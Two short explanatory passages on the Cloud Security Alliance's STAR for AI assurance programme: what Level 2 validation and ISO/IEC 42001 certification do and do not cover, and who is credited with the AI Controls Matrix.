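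At Level 2 the CSA made one useful change from the cloud version by requiring the self-assessment to go through Valid-AI-ted, which is optional for cloud services. Customers still need to know what the auditor examined. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company governs its AI, such as who approves a system and how staff handle risks. A well-governed company can still release a model that leaks data or can be tricked by attackers.

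Neither launch announcement mentions Yeoh, so they give no evidence that he was responsible for the AICM, although he became Chief Scientific Officer before the CSA released it or at about the same time. Catteddu wrote the introduction to the AICM and an earlier post introducing STAR for AI, and Reavis spoke at the programme's launch.
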